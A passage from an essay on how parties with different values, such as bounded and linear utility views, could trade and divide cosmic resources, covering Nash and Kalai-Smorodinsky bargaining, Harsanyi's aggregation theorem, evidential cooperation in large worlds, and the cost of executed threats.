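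Groups can also gain from trade because they have different attitudes to risk. Even a very advanced civilisation may not know whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. Suppose that one galaxy is certainly empty and two others each have an independent 60% chance of being empty. A cautious group wants one safe home and would gain nothing from a second galaxy. A bolder group wants as many galaxies as possible on average. If the cautious group takes the galaxy that is certainly empty and the bolder group takes the other two, the cautious group is sure of a home and the bolder group gets 1.2 galaxies on average. If they swapped, the cautious group would have only an 84% chance of a home and the bolder group would get just one galaxy.

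Investors often buy and sell because they have different expectations about the future. This reason for trade may become less important, since their expectations should differ less if everybody has excellent advice.

A party with only a small share of total wealth can still do well from such differences. Forethought imagines a multi-millionaire who longs to own every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He controls a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, but he could buy most of those coins because nearly every owner would rather have his money. Only museums and owners too attached to their coins would refuse to sell.

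### A thousand units

Suppose there are 1,000 units of resources, and only one is near home. L is someone like Ruth, who gets 0.99 of her possible value from the home unit and 0.01 from the other 999 together. S is a total utilitarian who values every unit equally, so each gives him 0.001 of his possible value.

If L and S split everything evenly, including the home unit, each gets a value of 0.5. L can then offer S her 499.5 distant units for his half of the home unit. L would lose 0.005 and gain 0.495, ending up with 0.99. S would lose 0.0005 and gain 0.4995, ending up with 0.999.

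Many other exchange rates would suit both of them. L values the home unit as much as about 99,000 distant units, while S would trade it for anything more than one. They still need a way to choose a rate, and economists have proposed several rules for this.

Under the rule that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, the parties choose the deal that gives the largest product of their gains over the default. If having no agreement is worth zero to both, the division above scores 0.99 × 0.999, or about 0.989. Changing the division in either direction lowers this product. Giving L 1% of the distant units raises her value only to 0.9901 but lowers S's to about 0.989, for a product of about 0.979. Giving S a tenth of the home unit raises his value only to 0.9991 but lowers L's to 0.891, for a product of about 0.890. Larger changes of either kind reduce the product further. The Nash solution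 is therefore to give L the home unit and S everything else. The solution is the same if the default is an even split, since the gains are then 0.49 and 0.499, and both changes again reduce their product.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four conditions leads to a different rule. Each party works out the largest gain it could hope for, and both then receive the same fraction of their own largest gain. If no agreement is worth zero to both, each could hope for at most 1, so the two should end up with equal values. L keeps the home unit, and if d is her share of the distant units, the rule requires

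0.99 + 0.01d = 0.999 × (1 − d)

The solution is d ≈ 0.0089. L therefore receives about 0.9% of the distant units, or nine of them.

| Division | Value for L | Value for S |
|---|---|---|
| Even split of everything | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Nash: L gets the home unit, S gets the rest | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky: L also gets about 9 distant units | 0.990 | 0.990 |

S loses about a hundred times as much from the nine extra units as L gains, and L's gain is too small to show in the table. The online essay *Gains from trade* criticises both rules. It argues that the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule is all about fairness, which generally lowers the expected total, and that the Nash rule multiplies two people's values together, which makes no intrinsic sense.

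The best argument for either rule is that it satisfies conditions that seem reasonable. One of Nash's conditions is that ruling out deals the parties would not have chosen anyway shouldn't change the result. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule can break that condition, but it satisfies another, which is that a party shouldn't end up worse off when new possibilities let it do better at every level of value for the other party.

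Nash's rule can break this second condition. Suppose two parties can have 0.75 each, or either can have 1 while the other gets nothing. They can also draw lots between these options, and each gets zero by default. Nash's rule gives them 0.75 each. Now suppose a new deal becomes possible, worth 1 to the first party and 0.7 to the second. Nash's rule picks it because its product is 0.7, compared with about 0.56 for the old deal. The second party therefore drops from 0.75 to 0.7, even though drawing lots could now give both parties more than before. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would use such a lottery to give each about 0.77.

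For L and S, the choice of rule matters much less than whether they trade. Either rule gives each of them at least 0.99, compared with 0.5 from an even split.

### Where the bargaining starts

*Gains from trade* also points out that both rules need a default. If two civilisations could only swap simple goods through a regulated wormhole, the default would be clear, because each could keep its own goods. L and S may have no such obvious default.

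Without a trade, L and S might fight. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argues that competitors with different values may do better on average by compromising than by fighting until one of them takes everything. If L and S are evenly matched, each has a 50% chance of winning a value of 1, so a fight is worth 0.5 to each before counting any damage, and the trade is worth nearly twice that.

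They may also start with unequal shares. If L begins with only 1% of everything, she can offer her ten distant units for the rest of the home unit. She goes from 0.01 to 0.99, and S still gains slightly, going from 0.99 to 0.999. But if S begins with 1%, L already has 0.99 and little reason to give anything away. Nash's rule would then let L keep about half of the distant units, and S would end up with about 0.5. So someone with limited values can do very well from a weak position, while someone with linear values may have to leave many resources to a partner who hardly wants them.

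### Two linear values and a hybrid good

L and S can both get nearly everything because they want different units. Now suppose that both parties have linear values and want to use the same units differently. One is a hedonist who cares only about bliss, and the other cares only about wisdom, which she thinks is good for people whether or not they enjoy it. Each unit is worth 1 to the party who wants it used that way and nothing to the other. An even split gives each half of what they want, and no exchange of units can make one better off without making the other worse off.

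The two parties may still gain if one use of a unit is valuable to both. Forethought suggests that they could create a hybrid good, such as a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise. If each party values this society at 0.8 per unit and they devote all the units to it, each gets 0.8 of the maximum, instead of the 0.5 it would get from an equal split. If each valued it at less than 0.5 per unit, they would do better to split the units.

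The hybrid doesn't have to be equally good for both. Suppose it is worth 0.9 to the hedonist and 0.3 to the lover of wisdom. She would reject a future with only the hybrid, because an even split gives her 0.5. But they could use 62.5% of the units for the hybrid and the rest for wisdom alone. He would get 0.9 × 0.625 ≈ 0.56, and she would get 0.3 × 0.625 + 0.375 ≈ 0.56, so both would do better than under an even split. More generally, a hybrid can help both parties whenever its values to the two of them add up to more than 1.

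Forethought calls two views resource-compatible if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. Dividing the units between L and S meets this condition. People with different linear views who want the same units would need a hybrid worth nearly 1 to each side. Such hybrids can exist when one side can get what it wants with very little loss to the other. Suppose most people don't care about digital minds but want the work they do, and treating the minds well reduces output by 1%. A workforce of happy digital minds is then worth 0.99 to the majority, and the minority who care about the minds' welfare could offer something else to make up the difference.

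A trade between people who want to maximise bliss and people who want to maximise wisdom is less promising. The structure that produces the most bliss per unit of energy may have no room for anything else, and the same may be true of wisdom. Forethought expects that any two linear views will usually favour highly specific uses of resources, so a compromise is unlikely to do much better than each side keeping its own share. If so, the share that each linear view controls before trading will largely determine how much it gets. Forethought's rough guess is that if one person in a thousand is altruistic, perhaps one in a hundred of the people with linear values will be.

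### Similar views with little to trade

Forethought gives an example of another difficulty. Annie and Bob both care about worship but worship different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob could each probably make a better bargain with Claudia than with each other, even though they seem to have more in common with each other. Both want resources for worship, and no act can worship both gods at once. But either could, for example, give up land that Claudia wants to protect in return for help with building temples.

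Forethought calls this the "narcissism of small differences". It could affect two hedonists who disagree about which experience is best, since each would consider what the other made nearly worthless.

Some similar views have little to gain from trade because each side already values most of what the other wants. If Annie thought Bob's worship was 90% as good as her own, an even split would already give her 95% of what she wanted. Small gains from trade can therefore mean either that two parties are almost satisfied or that they are complete rivals.

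### Dividing the universe by distance

The 2025 essay *Stratified Utopia* applies this kind of trade to the whole universe. It contrasts mundane values, such as raising children and going to parties, with exotic values, such as maximising total wellbeing. Mundane values are limited in much the same ways as Ruth's. Exotic values give equal weight to all times and places, and computer simulations may satisfy them just as well. The essay proposes giving nearby resources to mundane values and distant ones to exotic values.

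The result is a series of shells around the Earth. The innermost is our own world without factory farming or extreme poverty, where people still drive to school and have ordinary jobs. In the next shells out, people live for centuries. Further out they have new kinds of bodies, and beyond that they live in simulated worlds. Then come minds unlike ours, followed by beings designed for the greatest possible welfare. The outermost shell contains whatever our idealised values would favour, which might not include anyone at all. Barriers to information would stop the outer shells from unsettling the inner ones. People near the centre would have shorter and harder lives, so to compensate, those who would want it on reflection could move outwards when they died.

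The essay puts the probability of this outcome at about 5%, the product of its estimates for four premises. Resources must go to whoever values them most (75%). When the resources are divided, mundane and exotic values must have comparable influence (50%) and must still favour different resources (45%). The division must also last (30%).

The multiplication is correct if each figure assumes that the earlier premises hold. But the essay calls it naive, and some premises may depend on one another. If the division happened early, mundane values would probably still be focused on Earth, which makes the third premise more likely to hold. But the division would then have to last longer, which makes the fourth less likely to hold.

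To support the first premise, the essay argues that markets, wars, negotiations, a machine carrying out humanity's extrapolated wishes, and even a dictator with mixed values would all tend to produce the same division. In a war, for example, people with mundane values would use their strength to defend the Earth, and people with exotic values would use theirs to claim distant galaxies. A commenter instead expects the winner of a real war to take everything. I find the commenter more convincing about war, because a side strong enough to win 999 units may also be able to take the last one with little effort.

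The essay also says that the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules select the same division. This is true in its example because the two sides are symmetric. Near resources are worth 100 times as much as distant ones under mundane values, and the reverse holds under exotic values. L and S are not symmetric, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule moves a few distant units to L. If the default is an even split, as in the essay's example, it moves about four and a half units, half as many as before.

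The danger for the second premise is that one set of values dominates, such as those of a badly designed AI that wants to fill space with paperclips. The essay also considers aliens, citing an estimate by Hanson and his colleagues that humanity would control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies before meeting another expanding civilisation. It raises the concern that this could leave too little even for mundane values. That seems unlikely for anyone as modest as Ruth, since even 100,000 galaxies is an enormous number.

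Competition for the outer shells among people with different exotic values is probably a bigger problem. The example with 1,000 units has only one S. If ten groups with different linear values divided the 999 distant units equally and had no hybrid good, each would get about 0.1 of what it wanted. L would still have 0.99. Trade can therefore satisfy nearly everyone with limited values while leaving most people with linear values far from their best future.

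### Would the division be desirable?

The essay's main argument for the division is that nobody would have much to regret. People with exotic values would get 99% of the universe, which is 99% as good to them as having all of it, and people with mundane values would get nearly all they wanted from the other 1%. The author admits feeling that it isn't nice for one group to take almost all the stars, but replies that counting stars is a poor way to measure fairness, just as weighing two meals is a poor way to tell whether each diner got what they ordered.

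The essay raises two other objections. First, mundane values may grow when people reflect on them, so a bargain based on what people want now could give away something they would later want. Second, exotic values might deserve more than equal weight if the same resources would do more good when spent on them. The first objection is serious by the standard of idealised values, but not by Ruth's. The second assumes that both sides accept a common measure of good, but they are bargaining because they don't have one.

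One commenter thinks the author started from an attractive future and then looked for reasons to expect it. The author accepts this criticism and says the most likely future would have been a better place to start. The commenter also estimates that the division wastes more than 90% of the universe's value. Another reader asks whether anyone who wanted to live forever would have to leave the Earth. The author replies that this might be part of the bargain, but only if people with mundane values minded having immortal neighbours.

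The same critic's main objection is that some people's utopias are bad by other people's standards. One person may see wild nature as full of suffering, while another would find it close to torture to live in an environment managed entirely by AI. The critic thinks these two can't compromise. The author answers that people so troubled by suffering in nature usually care about its total amount, so they care much more about distant galaxies than about the Earth. They might tolerate wild animals here in return for a guarantee that nobody would spread them across space. This answer doesn't work for someone whose only concern is to end suffering on Earth.

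The author concedes that disputes over sacred sites are harder to resolve through trade. Some people would mourn if the Third Temple were never built on the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, and others would mourn if the Al-Aqsa Mosque were destroyed to make room for it. Dividing up distant galaxies doesn't resolve this dispute, because both groups want the same hill. Either group could in principle accept something else in exchange, but many believers would refuse any such trade.

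## Trade as a standard: when different values come to share one goal

After L and S have traded, somebody who saw only how they use the 1,000 units might think that they shared one goal. Both keep the home unit as L likes it, and both let S's project fill the distant galaxies. They could even hire one steward to manage everything and tell him to maximise

C = w × (value to L) + (1 − w) × (value to S)

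where w is the weight on L's value, a number between 0 and 1. A weighted sum like this is a compromise function. By the standard of trade, one future is better than another if it scores higher on the compromise function that the parties would agree to promote. They converge on what to do, though neither has changed their mind about what is good.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gave a reason for the steward to add the two values together rather than, for example, multiply them. His argument is now known as his aggregation theorem. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states it for a fixed group of people, with three conditions. First, each person ranks gambles by expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible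 outcome by its probability and adding the results. Second, the steward does the same on a scale of his own. Third, if everyone thinks one gamble is at least as good as another, the steward agrees, and if someone also thinks it is better, he ranks it higher. Economists call this third condition ex ante Pareto, because it applies before anyone knows how the gamble will turn out. If all three conditions hold, the steward must rank everything by a weighted sum of the people's values, with fixed weights.

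Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that needs little more than coin tosses. Let L's and S's values each run from 0 to 1, and let V be the steward's value, with V = 0 when both of them get nothing. In one coin toss, heads gives L a value of a and S a value of s, while tails gives them both nothing. In another, heads gives a to L alone and tails gives s to S alone. L has a 50% chance of a in both, and S has a 50% chance of s in both. Neither has a preference, so the steward can't have one either:

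½V(a, s) + ½V(0, 0) = ½V(a, 0) + ½V(0, s)

Since V(0, 0) is zero, V(a, s) = V(a, 0) + V(0, s). L also considers a certain value of a exactly as good as a probability a of getting 1. When S gets nothing either way, the steward has to agree with her, so V(a, 0) = a × V(1, 0). The same reasoning applies to S, which gives

V(a, s) = a × V(1, 0) + s × V(0, 1)

This is a weighted sum, and V(1, 0) and V(0, 1) are the weights.

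A steward who multiplied the values would sometimes overrule both parties. Suppose one coin toss gives L and S either 0.98 each or nothing, and another gives 1 to one of them and nothing to the other. Both prefer the second toss, because it is worth 0.5 to each on average and the first is worth 0.49. But the product of their values in the second is always zero, so the steward would choose the first.

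The proof assumes that any outcome for L can go with any outcome for S. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that other proofs don't need this assumption, though the weights may then not be unique. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, shows that if the steward nearly satisfies the third condition, his ranking stays correspondingly close to a weighted sum. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) extends the theorem to populations that vary in size, without assuming that people or society maximise expected value.

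Disagreement about probabilities is a bigger problem. Suppose two people both want as many galaxies as possible but disagree about a faint signal. One is 90% sure that aliens sent it and the other is 90% sure that they didn't, so both would bet a hundred galaxies on it. The bet only moves galaxies from one to the other, so a steward who gives them equal weight sees no gain in it, whatever he thinks of the signal. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that society can respect unanimous preferences both before and after the facts are known if everyone faces the same known risks, but not in general if the probabilities themselves are uncertain. Harsanyi's theorem therefore covers trades based on different values much better than trades based on different expectations.

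### Weights implied by a single bargain

L and S might simply make a deal without ever hiring a steward. Each possible deal can be plotted as a point on a graph, with its value to L on one axis and its value to S on the other. The set of points is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, as it does when the parties can choose between deals by lottery. If the set is convex, then for any efficient deal there is a straight line that touches the set at that point and has no possible deal beyond it. The slope of this line gives a pair of weights, and the deal maximises the weighted sum of the two values. Diffractor's *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)* describes this as a way to work out from the outcome alone how much each party counted.

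Without convexity, an efficient option may not maximise any weighted sum of the parties' values. In Ord's example of the two friends with Sunday projects, working together on one project is worth 10 to its owner and 4 to the helper. Suppose there is also a third option worth 6 to each. If they can't toss a coin, this option is efficient, because every alternative is worse for one of them. But it doesn't have the highest weighted sum under any weights that add up to 1, since its sum is always 6 and at least one of the joint projects always scores 7 or more. If they can toss a coin to choose between the joint projects, each gets 7 on average, so the third option is no longer efficient.

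This fact is weaker than Harsanyi's theorem because the weights can differ from one bargain to the next. Suppose that the hedonist and the lover of wisdom from the earlier example split 100 units of resources evenly every year. In the second year, a discovery doubles the bliss that he can get from each unit. The even split implies a weight on his values of 50% in the first year and 33% in the second. By their own values, he gets 150 and she gets 100 over the two years. But if she had taken all the units in the first year and ten in the second, leaving him ninety, he would have had 180 and she 110. People who bargain again each year can make an efficient deal every time and still waste resources overall. To avoid this, they need to promote one compromise function throughout.

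### When the weights matter

L and S hardly need to discuss the weights, because a wide range of them produces the same division. The home unit is worth 0.99 to her and 0.001 to him, so the steward gives it to L as long as her weight is above about 0.1%. A distant unit is worth about 0.00001 to her and 0.001 to him, so it goes to S as long as her weight is below about 99%.

They also have no common scale for comparing their values. Setting each party's best outcome at 1 is only a convention, and either could object to it. But starting from equal weights, multiplying S's values by 900, or L's by 90, would not move a single unit.

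The hedonist and the lover of wisdom fare much worse. If the hedonist has a weight of 51%, the sum is highest when he gets every unit, and at 49% it is highest when the lover of wisdom gets them all. At 50%, every division has the same total, so the sum gives no reason to prefer an even split. A hybrid good worth 0.8 per unit to each would help, because the steward would use every unit for it at any weight between 20% and 80%.

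| Parties | Weights on the first party that give the same result | Result |
|---|---|---|
| L and S | about 0.1% to 99% | L gets the home unit, S gets the rest |
| Hedonist and lover of wisdom, with a hybrid worth 0.8 to each | 20% to 80% | All units go to the hybrid |
| The same two, with a hybrid worth 0.9 to him and 0.3 to her | about 44% to 75% | All units go to the hybrid |
| The same two, with no hybrid | none on both sides of 50% | One party gets everything |

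Parties that trade can therefore give the steward the same instructions even if they disagree about the weights, provided that each unit is worth far more to one party than to the other or that one use suits them both. If they want the same resources, value them in proportion to the amount they get, and have no use that suits them both, agreeing on unequal weights means agreeing that one of them will get nothing. If ten such groups want the distant galaxies, the group with the highest weight gets all of them, however small its advantage.

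A forum post, *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, applies the theorem to a machine that would act on behalf of everyone, like the one Yudkowsky proposed. It argues that the machine should maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities, because otherwise it might choose something that everybody considers worse than an alternative. In reply, a commenter imagines one agent who cares only about turning 90% of the universe into paperclips and another who wants the same for staples. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of winning. A fair machine would give each a 50% chance. But nobody who maximises expected value can prefer a lottery between paperclips and staples to both outcomes.

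Another participant points out that the two agents could toss a coin first and then build a machine that serves the winner. The commenter accepts that this would technically work, but objects that the agents would have found the fair outcome themselves and the machine wouldn't represent their joint preferences. The objection seems right. The coin toss gives both agents a better chance than fighting would, but they have no common goal afterwards, and the loser has good reason to regret the machine.

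The same difficulty affects the Kalai-Smorodinsky division, in which L also receives about nine distant units. This division is compatible only with a weight of almost exactly 99%, and at that weight every division of the distant units has the same weighted total. If L thinks she is fairly entitled to the nine units, she has to write them into the agreement separately.

### Partners who can never meet

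All these bargains require the parties to communicate or at least affect one another. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, argues that people can sometimes cooperate without doing either.

Oesterheld starts with a game adapted from Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter and can't contact one another. Anyone who cooperates gives each of the others $2, and anyone who defects gets $5 for herself. Each cares only about her own money. They get $5 each if they all defect and $38 each if they all cooperate. But each person gets $5 more by defecting, whatever the others do. The letter also says that Hofstadter chose the recipients because they think about strange problems in similar ways.

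Causal decision theorists judge a choice by what it brings about, so they would defect. Evidential decision theorists judge a choice by what they should expect to happen if they make it. If a participant cooperates, that is evidence that people who think like her will cooperate too. If her cooperating raises the probability that each of the other 19 cooperates by p, her expected gain is 19 × $2 × p, or $38p. This is more than the $5 she gives up if p is above about 13%.

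The premise that she should count this evidence in favour of cooperating is controversial. Critics of evidential decision theory often describe a world where smoking is harmless but a gene causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer. Choosing to smoke would be evidence of having the gene, but abstaining wouldn't change one's genes. Cooperating because it is evidence that strangers will cooperate may look like the same mistake. A defender can reply that in Hofstadter's game the evidence comes from the reasoning itself, since the other participants are working through the same argument. Oesterheld also considers a version in which they are exact copies of her in identical circumstances. Her choice still doesn't affect theirs, but it is hard to believe that she should defect and expect them to cooperate.

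People on Earth usually have better evidence about what others will do than their own choices provide. Oesterheld therefore applies the argument to a universe, or a collection of universes, large enough to contain many distant beings who reason as we do but have different values. He imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and has already removed nearly all of it nearby. She can gain 1 more unit by her own values, or create a happy, artistic society worth 100 units to distant agents who value such things. Elsewhere, someone who loves art has filled her world with interesting things but neglected its suffering, which she could easily relieve. If the two reason alike, each one's choice to help the other's values is evidence that the other will help hers.

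To estimate how much to help, Oesterheld supposes that n such agents always make the same choice. Each can produce u units for her own values, or b units for each of k agents chosen at random. If they all help, each agent can expect

n × (k / n) × b = kb

so helping is better whenever kb is greater than u. If each can help only one other agent, she should do so whenever the other would gain more than she gives up. Her own values get no priority, and it makes no difference how many other agents refuse to help. Oesterheld admits that perfect correlation and perfect symmetry are unrealistic. Some agents might also be disposed to do the opposite of what we do, but they can't all be opposites of one another. If A does the opposite of B, and B does the opposite of C, then A and C do the same thing.

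Oesterheld uses Harsanyi's theorem to argue that agents whose situations differ should all promote the same weighted sum of their values, each in her own region. They don't need to coordinate if the total value is the sum of the values of the regions. But coordination would matter to someone who wants at least one proof of the Riemann hypothesis to exist somewhere, because a second proof is useless to her and she can't know whether anyone else is working on one.

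If an agent gives her own values extra weight, that is evidence that the others do too. Suppose each of two agents can take 10 units for herself or give 11 to the other. If both count their own values double, each takes the 10, although each would have received 11 if they had used equal weights. Oesterheld is moderately confident that biased weights always waste some value in this way, though he has no proof.

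Choosing unbiased weights is harder, for the same reason that L's and S's scales were a matter of convention. If a compromise gave equal weight to a millionaire's wishes and a beggar's, the millionaire would spend half her fortune on his wishes and receive little in return, so she would have no reason to join. Oesterheld prefers weights that give everyone equal gains, but acknowledges that this rule needs more work and that such weights may not exist. In one of his examples, three people own different amounts of strawberry and vanilla cake and could all gain from an exchange. But the weighted sum assigns each flavour to whoever gets the most from it after weighting, so unless two of them are exactly tied, at least one person gets no cake.

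He also thinks that agents should settle the weights before they learn whom these will favour. Suppose two people will each get a cake machine tomorrow. One likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the other has the opposite taste. Each can either keep one cake or give the other person 1.2 cakes. Both machines will make the same flavour, with strawberry and vanilla equally likely, and a cake is worth 2 to the person who prefers its flavour and 1 to the other. If both keep their own cakes, each gets an average value of 1.5. If they commit today to maximising the plain sum, whoever prefers the flavour will get 2.2 cakes, worth 4.4 to her, and the other will get none, so each can expect an average of 2.2. If they wait to see the flavour and then choose weights that let them both gain, the average is only 1.8. Committing today gives the best average, but it requires the person who gets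 no cake to keep to the agreement after she learns the flavour.

Even an agent who accepts all of this has to know what the distant agents want. Oesterheld thinks evolutionary psychology and the study of how cultures evolve can give us weak evidence about this. He expects nobody to have a precise description of those values in the foreseeable future, since we can't even describe our own precisely. He therefore suggests rules of thumb, such as helping many value systems at once and not damaging what others care about for a small gain. An agent also can't help anyone who has no interest in her part of the universe, which excludes distant people like Ruth, who care only about their own families and woods. The remaining partners will mostly have wide-ranging values and may be linear rivals, but they can still gain when one agent can provide, with few resources, something that another values highly,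 as in Oesterheld's example.

This idea is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds. The forum entry *Evidential cooperation in large worlds* lists Johannes Treutlein's *Modeling Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* (2023) and Lukas Finnveden's *ECL with AI* (2023) among the later work. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* lists other papers on asymmetric cases and on whether our choices resemble those of distant AIs, but notes that the topic is not one of the organisation's current research priorities.

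### Moral authority or only a truce

A sceptic may say that L and S have merely stopped fighting. John Rawls used the term modus vivendi for an agreement that people keep only while the balance of power makes it worthwhile. His example was religious toleration in the sixteenth century. Catholics and Protestants each thought a ruler should enforce the true religion, so either side might have abandoned toleration once that side was strong enough.

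Thomas Hobbes thought an agreement could bind people even if they had made it out of fear. David Gauthier set a stricter standard in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He argued that moral rules are those that rational people with different aims would accept for their mutual benefit, and that nobody may bring to the bargain what they gained by making others worse off. A robber, for example, can't use his loot as a bargaining chip. Gauthier also argued that it is rational to become someone who keeps fair bargains, even when cheating would pay, because people who can recognise this disposition will cooperate with those who have it. For two parties, his rule for dividing the gains gives the Kalai-Smorodinsky division.

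If Gauthier is right, L and S each have a reason to keep an agreement even after becoming stronger. But his argument depends on others being able to tell who is trustworthy. The argument is weakest when one party has become so powerful that it no longer needs partners.

Harsanyi looked for moral authority in impartiality. He asked what a sympathetic person would choose if she had an equal chance of being anyone, and concluded that she would give everyone's values equal weight. Gauthier's bargainers know who they are and what they can offer, so the two approaches can give very different results for linear rivals. But for L and S the results differ by only about nine distant units, so people who disagree about where moral authority comes from can still endorse nearly the same division.

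Harsanyi's theorem doesn't by itself make the compromise function a measure of welfare. The economist Amartya Sen objected that values based on people's choices between gambles may not be amounts of wellbeing. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate this with two people who could have 5 units of wellbeing each, or 10 for one and none for the other. Total wellbeing is the same either way, but if the values in the sum are the square roots of wellbeing, the equal outcome scores about 4.5 and the unequal one about 3.2. Greaves replies that "wellbeing" had no precise numerical meaning before decision theory supplied one, so Harsanyi was free to use gambles to measure it. Even if she is right, L and S might value things other than anybody's wellbeing, such as trees.

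A bargain can also be bad even if it satisfies everyone who takes part. Suppose S could raise his share of possible value from 0.98 to 0.99 by using a billion miserable digital minds as workers, and neither he nor L cares about them. Using them would raise the compromise function as long as S has any weight in it. Gauthier accepted a similar conclusion when he held that animals fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit. Many people see this as a reason to reject the theory.

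Including the digital minds among the parties is the obvious remedy, but L and S can't settle by bargaining who is entitled to bargain, since they would first need to know who should take part. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* points out that including every new being would also give people an incentive to create, destroy or alter others to shift the total in their own favour. If each new mind carried the same weight as L, S could create a billion supporters to outweigh L.

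Moral realists have a further objection. Forethought observes that giving everyone what they want may be very different from finding the best way to combine their judgements about what is right. Suppose nine people in ten are sure that the digital workers can't suffer, and the tenth is sure that they can. A bargain might give the nine most of the workers and the tenth a small reserve where the workers rest. But if the group treated everyone's opinion as evidence, it might decide that a 10% chance of enormous suffering was reason enough to protect all the workers.

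### What a defender needs

A defender of trade as a standard has to say whose values count and justify that choice without appealing to a bargain. She might include every being that can be harmed, or let duties to outsiders limit what the parties may agree to. Either way, she relies on a moral claim that some of the parties may reject.

She also needs the parties to agree roughly on the probabilities and to keep the same weights from one decision to the next. If their values fit together as well as L's and S's do, she can leave the exact weights open. If they are linear rivals, she has to justify a particular set of weights, or settle for a division of resources or a lottery, neither of which gives them a common goal. To extend the standard to beings who can never meet, she must also defend evidential reasoning, or something close to it, and know those beings' preferences well enough to avoid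 harming them by mistake.

Under these conditions, she can call a future better for the parties as a group without deciding whose view of what is good is right. L can agree and still say that, by her own values, the best future would have given her everything. She has little reason to say so, since the trade already gives her 99% of what she wants, but a linear rival who received nothing would have strong reason to.

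## Threats, unequal power and broken agreements

L and S each got about 99% of what they wanted because each had something that the other valued more. But S could have tried to get L's galaxies by threatening to destroy her home unless she handed them over.

### How a threat differs from an offer

When Victoria offers to give money to the poor if Paul stops eating meat, he can refuse and be no worse off than if they had never met. A threat removes that option. In an example from Forethought, Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. She commits to mistreating many animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will spend on things he considers worthless. Whether he gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world would have been better without Alice.

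If Bob refuses, Alice gains nothing by hurting the animals, so she needs to convince him in advance that she would do it anyway. Suppose she demands 10 units of resources, carrying out the threat would use up 1 unit of her own, and she thinks there is a 95% chance Bob will hand them over. Her expected gain is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1 = 9.45 units, so the threat is well worth making, even though she expects to end up hurting the animals one time in twenty. A threat that is carried out because the target refused is called an executed threat.

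Alice can extort Bob because he cares about animals. A selfish person can be pressured only through threats to his own life and property, which he can guard, but Alice can threaten any animal anywhere, including animals she breeds for the purpose. Forethought adds that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats themselves. They could therefore lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody executed a threat. But some moral people would refuse on principle to give in, which protects them if extortionists know they would refuse.

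Alice could also threaten to withhold something good. Forethought worries less about this, because threatening to do something Bob hates usually gives her more leverage for the same resources. Threats to withhold are also harder to recognise. Suppose Alice says she will close her animal sanctuary unless Bob pays. This is a threat if she would otherwise have kept it open, but an offer if she was about to close it for lack of money, and Bob may have no way to find out which.

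### The arithmetic of executed threats

Suppose that 1% of all resources goes to executed threats and the other 99% to good things. If a unit of bad is exactly as bad as a unit of good is good, the future is worth

0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98

of the maximum, so the threats have done little damage. If each unit of bad is 100 times as bad as a unit of good is good, the future is worth

0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01

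which is slightly worse than nothing. More generally, if bads weigh w times as much as goods, the total falls below zero once the share spent on executed threats exceeds 1/(1 + w). That share is half of all resources when w is 1, about 9% when w is 10, and just under 1% when w is 100.

Bads might weigh this much because agony matters more morally than joy, or because the same resources can produce far more agony than joy. A classical utilitarian who rejects the first reason could still accept the second.

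Neither the 1% nor the 100 is an estimate. Forethought says it hasn't studied threats in depth, and that little has been written publicly about them because learning about the subject can make threats more likely. Extortionists would rather get what they demand than carry out their threats, so the true share could be far below 1%.

### Which views survive

The damage also depends on how a view adds up good and bad. Some views are bounded above, meaning that no future, however large, can be worth more than a fixed amount. The function that described Ruth's concerns is bounded above by 1. Suppose somebody uses the same function, with k equal to 1, to judge the whole future.

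They still have to decide how to count the bads. Joint summing subtracts the bads from the goods and then applies the function to the result. Separate summing applies a function to the goods and another to the bads, and then subtracts. Forethought compares a future with 10 units of good and 1 of bad to a future with 5 units of good and no bad. Under joint summing, the first counts as 9 units of good, worth 0.9999, so it is better than the second, worth 0.993. If separate summing uses Ruth's function for both goods and bads, the single unit of bad subtracts 0.632, which leaves the first future worth only about 0.37, so the second is better.

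Now suppose that there are 1,000 units, with 10 going to executed threats and 990 to good things.

| How the view counts value | Bads weigh the same as goods | Bads weigh 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded above, summed jointly | almost 1 | below 0 |
| Bounded above and below, summed separately | about 0 | about 0, or negative if the lower bound is further from zero |
| Bounded above only, summed separately | −9 | −999 |
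| Linear, as a share of the maximum | 0.98 | −0.01 |

Forethought calls a future mostly great if it is worth more than half as much as the best feasible one. If executed threats use up a small but meaningful share of resources, it thinks a mostly great future is likely only in the case where value is bounded above, people sum goods and bads jointly, and bads don't weigh heavily. The 10 bad units then cancel 10 of the 990 good ones, and the remaining 980 are still far more than enough for a mostly great future. If people sum goods and bads separately, 10 bad units bring the bads almost to their lower bound, and if there is no lower bound, the bads can outweigh any amount of good.

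The figure of 0.98 for linear views is too optimistic because it assumes that everyone uses the other 990 units as the view recommends. If a view's supporters control only 100 units and the rest are worth nothing to them, the future is worth 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09. Most of that loss comes from rivals with other values and would occur even if nobody made threats. Forethought therefore considers a mostly great future uncertain on these views, and unlikely unless the rivals can want resources used in the same ways.

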